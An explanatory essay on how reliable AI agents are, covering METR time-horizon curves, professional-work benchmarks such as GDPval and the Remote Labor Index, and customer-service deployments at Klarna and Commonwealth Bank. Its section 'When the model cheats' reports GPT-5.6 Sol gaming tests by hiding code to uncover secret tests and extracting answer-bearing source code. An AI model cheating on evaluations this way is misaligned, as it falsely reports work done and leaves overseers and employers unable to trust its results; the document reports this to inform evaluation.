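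Accuracy does not guarantee reliability on the other dimensions. An agent that succeeds on 99% of test tasks may be unable to identify the 1% it got wrong, and those failures may be expensive. It may also do much worse when customers word their requests differently from the test.

In *New Paper*, their announcement of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unreliability stopped mattering in high-stakes work without supervision. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They reject a straight-line extension of the trend, which they admit would bring perfect reliability within three years, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is a reasonable guess, but the study doesn't test it.

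Much office work requires less reliability. In the invented refund example, an unchecked agent with 90% accuracy was slightly cheaper than a clerk when a missed error cost $50. For such work, the agent should be compared with the clerk, but the study didn't have people repeat the same tasks. A rough comparison is still possible for GAIA. A person who succeeded on 90% of attempts, about the typical human level, would have an outcome consistency of at least 0.64 however the mistakes were distributed across tasks, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.5.

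The newest model in the study dates from May 2026. Claude Opus 5's results on Li and colleagues' office tasks suggest that later models can still complete many more tasks at least once than they complete every time.

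## How task length shrinks when more reliability is demanded

Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, so a firm that wants fewer failures has to give its agent shorter tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this with the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The best-known figures, which forecasters also use to predict when AI will automate research, are for a 50% success rate. That rate is too low for most employers to leave an agent unchecked.

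Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Its 99% horizon could be a few minutes or a few seconds, depending on which curve describes its failures.

### From human times to a curve

METR's current test suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person takes about 45 minutes to train a simple model that sorts items into categories and about four hours to train a robust image model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

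METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it uses experts' estimates instead.

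Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people timed on the tasks are a very small and biased sample. Leaving out failed attempts probably also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. On the other hand, the contractors start without background in the project, and someone who already knew it would be faster. If all the human times were wrong by the same factor, every horizon would change by that factor and the ratios between them would stay the same.

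The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight attempts per task for the original study. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time t:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^b)

Here T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve *log-logistic*. If T₅₀ is four hours and b is 1, the agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

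A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even on the tasks it always completed, six successes in six attempts don't establish 99% reliability, because an agent with an 89% chance of success on each attempt would succeed six times in a row about half the time.

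### The gap between 50% and 80%

The table shows METR's estimates for six models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, where tdo (2025) collected them.

| Model and test suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (original) | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| o3 (original) | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 22% |
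| GPT-5 (original) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (current, first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (current) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 19% |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. An employer who followed only the 50% figures during 2025 would have greatly overestimated the gain for work that has to succeed most of the time.

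The proportional gap between the 50% and 80% horizons doesn't necessarily widen over longer periods. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the 80% horizon at almost the same rate. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was also about three times Claude Opus 4.6's.

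Estimates for single models are also uncertain. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

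### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a simple explanation for the gap. He borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Its central quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent's hazard rate h stays the same throughout a task. The chance of getting through a task of length t is then:

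S(t) = e^(−ht)

The horizon for a success rate p is the length at which S(t) equals p, which is −ln(p)/h. Dividing the horizon for p by the horizon for another success rate q removes h:

T_p / T_q = ln(p) / ln(q)

The 80% horizon should therefore be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

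Under this model, the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The agent completes half of its 12-hour tasks and a quarter of its 24-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, because the agent has to get through both halves. The earlier calculation for tasks with several steps uses the same model, but measures length in steps instead of minutes.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic one, with one fewer parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error of 0.32. But all six models in the table are below 0.32, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are far below.

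### A chance of failure that falls

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who used a *Weibull distribution*. This adds a second parameter, k, to the constant-hazard model:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The parameter λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises when k is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model. According to Ord, these values cluster around 0.6 and changed little as models improved, so the progress came from larger values of λ.

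The ratio between two horizons is now the old ratio raised to the power 1/k:

T_p / T_q = (ln(p) / ln(q))^(1/k)

With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of it. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, the longest task it can do with 99% reliability shrinks from about 10 minutes to about 37 seconds. This result is very sensitive to k, and would be 1 minute 42 seconds if k were 0.7.

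A falling hazard makes success on long tasks more likely than a constant hazard would. Doubling the task from 12 to 24 hours lowers this agent's success rate from 50% to 35%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But more of the failures happen on short tasks, which is a disadvantage for a firm that wants high reliability.

Demanding more reliability also means a longer wait for agents that can provide it. If all horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given task length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, and about six years after with k = 0.6.

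A test that mixes easier and harder tasks can show a falling hazard even if the agent doesn't become safer as it works. Suppose a test has two kinds of task, each with a constant hazard, and the agent's half-life is one hour on one kind and 16 hours on the other. On four-hour tasks it succeeds 6% and 84% of the time, an average of 45%. On 16-hour tasks it almost never succeeds at the harder kind and succeeds half the time at the easier kind, an average of 25%. If the hazard were constant across the whole test, the average would have fallen from 45% to 4%. Ord raised this possibility in his original essay, and GPT-5's mix of tasks it always passes and tasks it always fails suggests that differences in difficulty explain at least part of the falling hazard. A supervisor therefore shouldn't relax just because an agent has got through the first hour.

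### What the human curve implies

The people METR tested have a Weibull shape parameter k of about 0.37, lower than the agents'. They completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. A Weibull curve with k = 0.37 predicts 22% at 12 hours, while a constant hazard predicts only 0.4%, because 12 hours is eight half-lives. Ord's essay gives 6.25% for a constant hazard because it counts each doubling of length as one half-life, but it correctly concludes that people do better than a constant hazard predicts.

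If a person and an agent both had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, these values imply that the person would succeed on 31% of 48-hour tasks and the agent on 20%. On half-hour tasks, the agent would do better, succeeding on 90% compared with the person's 81%. People's success rate may fall more slowly as tasks get longer because they are better at noticing and correcting their earlier mistakes. This pattern would favour giving agents many short assignments and leaving the long ones to staff.

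The human data also mix people of different ability, which flattens the curve just as mixing different kinds of task does. Taken literally, k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours give people a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds. Skilled programmers can surely complete longer tasks than that 99 times out of 100. The curve describes a group of contractors working quickly on unfamiliar problems, so a firm can't use it to predict how often its own experienced staff will make mistakes on routine work.

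### Why the data can't choose between the curves

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic one. Each fitted better for seven of the 14 models, and the log-logistic fitted slightly better overall. Yet Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, a gap of that size would mean 37 seconds instead of about 12 minutes. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in principle, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

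The two curves are nearly the same at moderate success rates, where the data are most informative, but diverge at very high and very low rates. The size of the gap depends on how the curves are fitted. The last column of the table uses a log-logistic curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons as the Weibull.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
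| 50% | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 36 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 s | 1 min 22 s |
| 99.9% | 1 min 2 s | 0.8 s | 3.5 s |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves here differ by a factor of only about two at 99% reliability, but even that could change a firm's decision. Suppose the agent with a 12-hour horizon handles refund requests that take a clerk five minutes. It would fail on 3.5% of them under the Weibull curve, 2.5% under the log-logistic curve and 0.5% under a constant hazard. In the earlier invented example, an agent costs $0.50 per request and an unchecked clerk costs $15.00 when a missed error costs $500. Including missed errors, the unchecked agent would cost $17.76 per request under the Weibull curve, $13.20 under the log-logistic curve and $2.90 under a constant hazard. The clerk would be cheaper only under the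 Weibull curve.

METR's published 50% and 80% horizons are enough to calculate the rest of its curve. The implied 99% horizon is about 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5. It is hard to believe that the newer model was less reliable on very short tasks. The 99% figure depends strongly on the slope of the curve, which METR fitted mainly to harder tasks.

### Too few tasks, and some faulty ones

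METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. Even a perfect score on 100 such tasks would be weak evidence of 99% reliability, because an agent with a true success rate of 97% has a 5% chance of getting one.

Faulty tasks also make high-reliability horizons hard to measure. If two short tasks in 100 are impossible because of an error in the scoring program, no agent can score above 98% without cheating, so it will appear to have no 99% horizon. Such failures also flatten the fitted curve, which makes the 80% horizon look shorter relative to the 50% one. METR (2026) changed or removed flawed and easily exploited tasks when it introduced the current suite in January, but finding every fault is difficult. The Princeton researchers had to discard almost half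 of τ-bench's airline tasks for similar reasons.

For the strongest models, the 50% horizon has the opposite problem, a shortage of long tasks. The January update raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but only five last 16 hours or more. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already called the new suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do most of it. David Rein of METR wrote of the measurement for Claude Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

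### When the model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol's results depended on a judgement about cheating. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

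The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, and METR considers neither figure reliable. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate what the model could have done honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. An employer has good reason to count it as a failure, because an agent that makes a refund test pass without issuing the refund hasn't helped the customer.

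METR notes that the instructions in the agent software may also affect how often a model cheats, so a firm that uses different instructions could see more or less cheating.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which their tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, few tasks limit its resources, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored the work.

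METR has since turned to other kinds of test. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly under tight limits. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

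Figures from real research work suggest that success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant hazard, doubling the task length would have lowered the success rate from 46% to 21%. With a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, it would have fallen to 31%. Researchers who tested labour-market tasks also found a flatter curve than METR's.

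The slow decline in success probably reflects a mixture of easy and hard work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The slow decline isn't a sign of reliability, because success was already below half on the shorter tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from company data of this kind that METR's horizons, when extended to newer models, greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. The comparison is uneven because the companies' tasks and ways of judging success differ from METR's. Still, results on the office tasks described earlier also suggest that the horizons overstate practical ability. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, all three curves predict at least 96% success on a five-minute task. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any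 model in METR's estimates above except GPT-5.6 Sol, completed only about two thirds of Li and colleagues' tasks on a single attempt.

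## Professional work assignments done by models

Much paid work produces a memo, a spreadsheet or a design, which a program can't simply mark right or wrong, so three tests have people judge such work. In the second half of 2025, the best models passed about 70% of the time on one test, 48% on another and 2.5% on the third. The models were of about the same generation, so most of the difference must come from the assignments and the pass marks.

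### Short written assignments from thousands of job tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 selected the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, about 63% of the database. GPT-5 then turned these into realistic assignments of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. The results cover 12,078 assignments based on 6,648 tasks.

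The MIT researchers gave each assignment to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with a limit of 700 words per answer. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation then scored all five answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. The researchers didn't tell these workers that AI had written the answers. An answer that scores from 4 to 6 is useful after editing. A 7 meets the minimum requirements without editing, an 8 matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better than an average worker's.

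Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. An employer who wants what an average worker would produce could therefore use about half of the answers unedited.

News reports of the study usually give a figure of 65%. According to Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026), it comes from an April 2026 version with about 17,000 ratings, which showed a rise from roughly 50% in 2024 to 65% in 2025. In the July version, which has over 60,000 ratings, the researchers estimate that the best models went from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025 on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. If that pace continues, they expect 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

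Success rates ranged by job type from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for the written side of installation, maintenance and repair. Office and administrative support, the type closest to refund desk work, had a 63.9% success rate.

These scores depend on what the rater noticed. The raters read the answers but didn't have to use them, so they could easily miss a plausible false statement. In the legal research tests described earlier, some errors were found only when someone read the cited case. A score of 7 therefore means an answer looked usable to an experienced person.

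### Comparison with a professional's version

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval uses assignments from people's actual work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy, with an average of 14 years' experience. Each assignment includes a detailed request and the professional's own finished version, and about two thirds also include reference files. The work includes legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). The published scores come from 220 of the 1,320 assignments. Those 220 took the professionals 6.7 hours on average.

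Other people from the same occupation then compared the model's version with the professional's, without labels. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes. A model passes if the grader prefers its version or rates the two as equal. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest pass rate at launch, 47.6%. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so any single comparison is fairly uncertain.

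To find out how bad the losing work was, Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate a sample of GPT-5's failures. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. The experts judged the work unfit for use in about 29% of the ratings, including the catastrophic ones. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's version. In the remaining 48% or so, the expert found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

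The 3% is a share of GPT-5's failures rather than of all its work. The paper's cost analysis gives GPT-5 a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons, and at most about 1.8% of its work was catastrophic. Up to 18 catastrophic cases in every 1,000 assignments would still be far too many for a hospital that uses the output unchecked.

Newer models have very probably passed 47.6%, since OpenAI's models had been improving at a roughly constant rate. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this benchmark, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The article doesn't give the score itself, so it doesn't show how often the model now matches a professional.

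### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested models on 240 complete freelance projects, ranging from 3D animation and architecture to audio editing and data analysis. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, bought most of the projects from freelancers who had done them for clients through the platform Upwork. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

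The agent gets the brief and the client's files. Three evaluators then vote on whether its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the *automation rate*. When the benchmark launched, the agent Manus had the highest rate, 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Those six accounted for only 1.2% of the projects' total price, so they were cheaper than average.

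Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes were mainly in audio, images, report writing and interactive charts.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of careful judging than it seems, because two people who each rejected 97.5% of the projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The team's audit of every project the evaluators passed is more reassuring.

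By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8% on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The index has only 240 projects, so the margin of error for Fable 5's score spans about 11% to 21%, and the gap between the other two models is five projects. This leaderboard predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Part of the increase since launch comes from a better setup. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the new ones had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client might, and the first agent then revised it. Employers can use the same methods, so the higher figures are a fair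 guide to what these models can do, but they don't show how much the models alone have improved.

### One assignment under three pass marks

Suppose a shop manager wants a report on last quarter's refunds, with totals by reason and a recommendation. A model gets the totals right and makes a sensible recommendation. A professional analyst gives the same totals but also points out that one product caused a third of the refunds.

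| Test | What the judge has to decide | Result for the model's report |
|---|---|---|
| MIT study | Would a manager accept it without edits? | Passes with a 7 |
| GDPval | Is it at least as good as the professional's version? | Fails, because the professional noticed more |
| Remote Labor Index | Does it satisfy the brief as well as the professional's version, and would a reasonable client accept it? | May pass, if the brief asked only for totals and a recommendation |

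The same report can pass one test and fail another because the tests have different pass marks. If GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its GDPval comparisons and, as ratings of its failures suggest, 29% of those losses were unfit for use, then at most about 18% of its work was unfit. With a pass mark closer to the MIT study's, GPT-5 might have scored over 80% on GDPval instead of 39%.

The size and type of the projects probably explain the Remote Labor Index's low scores. The pass mark doesn't, since the index's evaluators could accept a report that loses on GDPval. A client on Upwork might order the report together with a cleaned-up spreadsheet, an interactive dashboard, a narrated training video and a poster for the staff room. If the model had a 70% chance of doing each of the five parts acceptably, and the failures were independent, it would complete the whole project only 17% of the time. Its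 chance with the video would probably be below 70%, because the index includes a lot of visual work that models do badly.

At the other extreme, the prompt in the MIT study would have included the refund figures, and the model would only have had to write the text. The relevant result depends on which parts of the work the shop would give the model. If an employee collects the figures and will accept an adequate memo, the MIT result is the closest guide.

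### Why task length mattered less than in METR's tests

In the MIT study, success fell only gradually as tasks got longer. When a task takes a person ten times as long, the predicted share of usable answers drops from 60% to about 53%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data, it would drop to about 34%.

The researchers checked several possible reasons for the difference. METR's suite includes tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones hardly changed its slope. Errors in the workers' estimates of how long a task takes could flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. Mixing strong and weak models could also flatten it, but most of the individual models' curves were about as flat. The researchers suspect that the type of work matters more. METR uses software and research tasks with fairly definite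 solutions, while ordinary jobs draw on a wider mix of knowledge and skills.

On the Remote Labor Index, newer models were no less successful on projects that had taken freelancers longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that models fail at some things a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Across such varied work, the time a person needs doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do. On GDPval, however, models did best on assignments of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

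The type of work can't be the whole explanation, because the MIT curve was almost as flat for computing and mathematical jobs alone. The format of the assignments probably matters too. Those computing tasks took people 20 hours on average, but the model was given a description of about 150 words and replied in at most 700 words. A person may spend most of the 20 hours finding information or building and testing something. If the assignment supplies the information and asks only for text, the model has little more to do than on a two-hour task.

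Unreliable scoring would also flatten the curve. Suppose raters accept 30% of bad answers and reject 20% of good ones. If the true success rate fell from 80% on short tasks to 40% on long ones, the measured rate would fall only from 70% to 50%. Only one person rated each answer in the MIT study, so scoring errors probably flattened its curve somewhat.

When success rates fall this slowly with task length, time horizons can be very misleading. Raising the success rate from 60% to 66% at every length would multiply the 60% horizon by ten. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate itself, even though their data show task lengths doubling every 2.7 months.

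A firm also can't make models much more reliable by giving them shorter assignments of this kind. If the tasks were a tenth as long, a 60% success rate would rise by only about six points. The study estimates that even the best models of 2025 reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

### Vague requests and reworded ones

GDPval's requests are more precise than most managers' emails. To see how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find figures in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter requests, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

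This differs from prompt sensitivity because the shorter requests contain less information. A person would probably do worse with them too. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5's performance dropped more than a person's would, because the paper doesn't report having professionals work from the shorter requests. The professionals who produced the original versions knew the context from their own jobs.

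For the refund report, the manager might write any of these:

- **Full request:** "Using the sheet 'Q3 refunds', give me totals by reason on one page. Leave out exchanges."
- **Reworded request:** "I need a one-page summary of refund totals by reason. The data is in 'Q3 refunds', and exchanges shouldn't count."
- **Vague request:** "Can you summarise last quarter's refunds?"

A new employee who got the vague request might well include exchanges, and it would hardly be their fault. A model that leaves out exchanges after the full request but includes them after the reworded one has made a mistake a competent employee wouldn't. To tell the two problems apart, the shop would have to run each version many times. If the model wrongly includes exchanges in one of 20 runs with each of the first two requests and in 12 of 20 with the vague one, the missing information is the cause.

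A manager can fix a vague request by adding the missing detail, or the model can ask for it. Neither helps if the model has every detail and still responds differently when the request is reworded. None of the three tests compares requests that differ only in phrasing. The MIT researchers used the same prompt for every model and acknowledge that its wording may have influenced the answers.

Some failures fit neither description. GPT-5 often produced slides and documents with obvious layout faults, so Patwardhan and colleagues added general instructions to convert each file to images and inspect them. The share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by about five percentage points. A professional would look over the slides without being told to, so leaving out that instruction didn't make the original requests vague.

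Models must find the context for their assignments in GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. One finance assignment simulates the takeover of a snack company and gives the model about 2,000 files to search. The best model completed 12% of the work across 11 fields, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. This suggests that gathering context is still hard for models, but the assignments are also difficult in other ways, and safety filters lowered some models' scores.

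### Repeat attempts, follow-up questions and missed errors

As with the two refund agents described earlier, a 48% pass rate on GDPval doesn't show whether a model fails on the same assignments each time. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model do every assignment three times but combined the results into one win rate. In the MIT study, the five answers to an assignment came from five different models, and the Remote Labor Index has one verdict per project for each agent. So none of the three reports the share of assignments on which a model succeeds every time.

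A narrower test, AA-AnalystAgent, asks questions that require a model to find figures in real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. However, these questions have definite answers, unlike most of the work in the three larger tests.

The tests also leave out conversation with the client. The MIT assignments had to be self-contained, GDPval gives a model one request and takes one reply, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need contact with the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on GDPval and the index wouldn't show that AI could do a whole digital profession. Leaving out conversation can also make models look worse than they are. A client who received an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one would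 complain, and the agent might then produce the full video.

None of the tests measures what it would cost a firm to find the bad work. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's version, more than a quarter of the time the professionals took to do the work. The index's evaluators took only about 11 minutes, but they could compare the agent's work with a finished professional version, which an employer wouldn't have. Neither figure measures how many serious errors a reviewer would miss.

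Using another model to check the work is risky. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models' projects matched the human evaluators'. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. Even if the judge passed every project that people accepted, people had rejected about two thirds of the projects it passed.

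In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer has to open and inspect the 3D file to discover this.

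## Firms that gave customer service to models

Benchmarks of professional work mostly leave out customers, but several large firms have let models deal with real customers. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Salesforce gave software some of their customer service work and linked this to their staffing. Because the occupation is the same, their results are easier to compare than results from different occupations. However, almost all the figures come from the firms themselves, which report completed conversations and savings more readily than false answers.

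### Klarna's 700 agents

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models to answer questions and manage refunds and returns. That February, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11 and were as satisfied as with human agents. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and Klarna expected $40 million in extra profit that year.

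If the chats continued at the same rate, $40 million would be about $1.45 per chat. Extra mistakes costing $50 each would cancel that out if they occurred in 3% of chats. The drop in repeat inquiries is some evidence against such an increase, since a customer with an unsolved problem often comes back. But some customers give up, and those who believe a false answer have no reason to ask again.

The 700 is an estimate of work, and it doesn't mean that 700 Klarna employees lost their jobs. According to a statement in HubSpot's *What Klarna’s AI Assistant Accomplished*, Klarna buys customer service from four or five outside companies, so many of the lost jobs would have been there. Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna's own workforce fell from about 4,500 to 3,500 after it stopped hiring in late 2023. About 20% of its staff leave each year, so the hiring freeze alone would have brought 4,500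 down to 3,600 in twelve months.

In May 2025 Klarna started hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had suffered, according to *Building an Agentic Enterprise*. Finextra attributes the hiring to customers who want to talk to a human, though lower quality could also mean wrong answers. Siemiatkowski described the hiring as a shift in priorities and denied that Klarna was retreating from AI, according to *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025).

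Klarna kept the assistant. In an interview excerpted by OODAloop, Siemiatkowski said that it still handled about 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people, and that the new hires would take more demanding conversations. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that by November 2025 he said it was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million.

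The rise from 700 to 800 doesn't necessarily mean the assistant was doing more. The 2024 figures work out to about 3,300 conversations a month per agent, and the later ones to about 1,600 errands per person. If a conversation and an errand are different units, the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

In its results for the end of 2025, reproduced in Chrysalis Investments' *Klarna accelerates U.S. growth and delivers $1bn revenue*, Klarna credits AI for a 104% rise in revenue and a 49% fall in headcount since late 2022. Klarna's assistant launched more than a year after that period began, so it can't have caused the whole decline in headcount.

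### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told Australia's Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot that talks to callers on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia said that AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and staff were working overtime, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The union also took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

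In August, days before the next hearing, the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts. It apologised and let the workers choose between staying, moving to another role and leaving. The bank said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant, in a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

Even if the bank was right about the 2,000 calls, that reduction was too small on its own to justify cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five full-time staff work about 1,700 hours a week, so removing 2,000 calls a week would free that much time only if each call took about 50 minutes. At ten minutes a call, including the notes afterwards, it would save the work of about nine full-time staff. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later.

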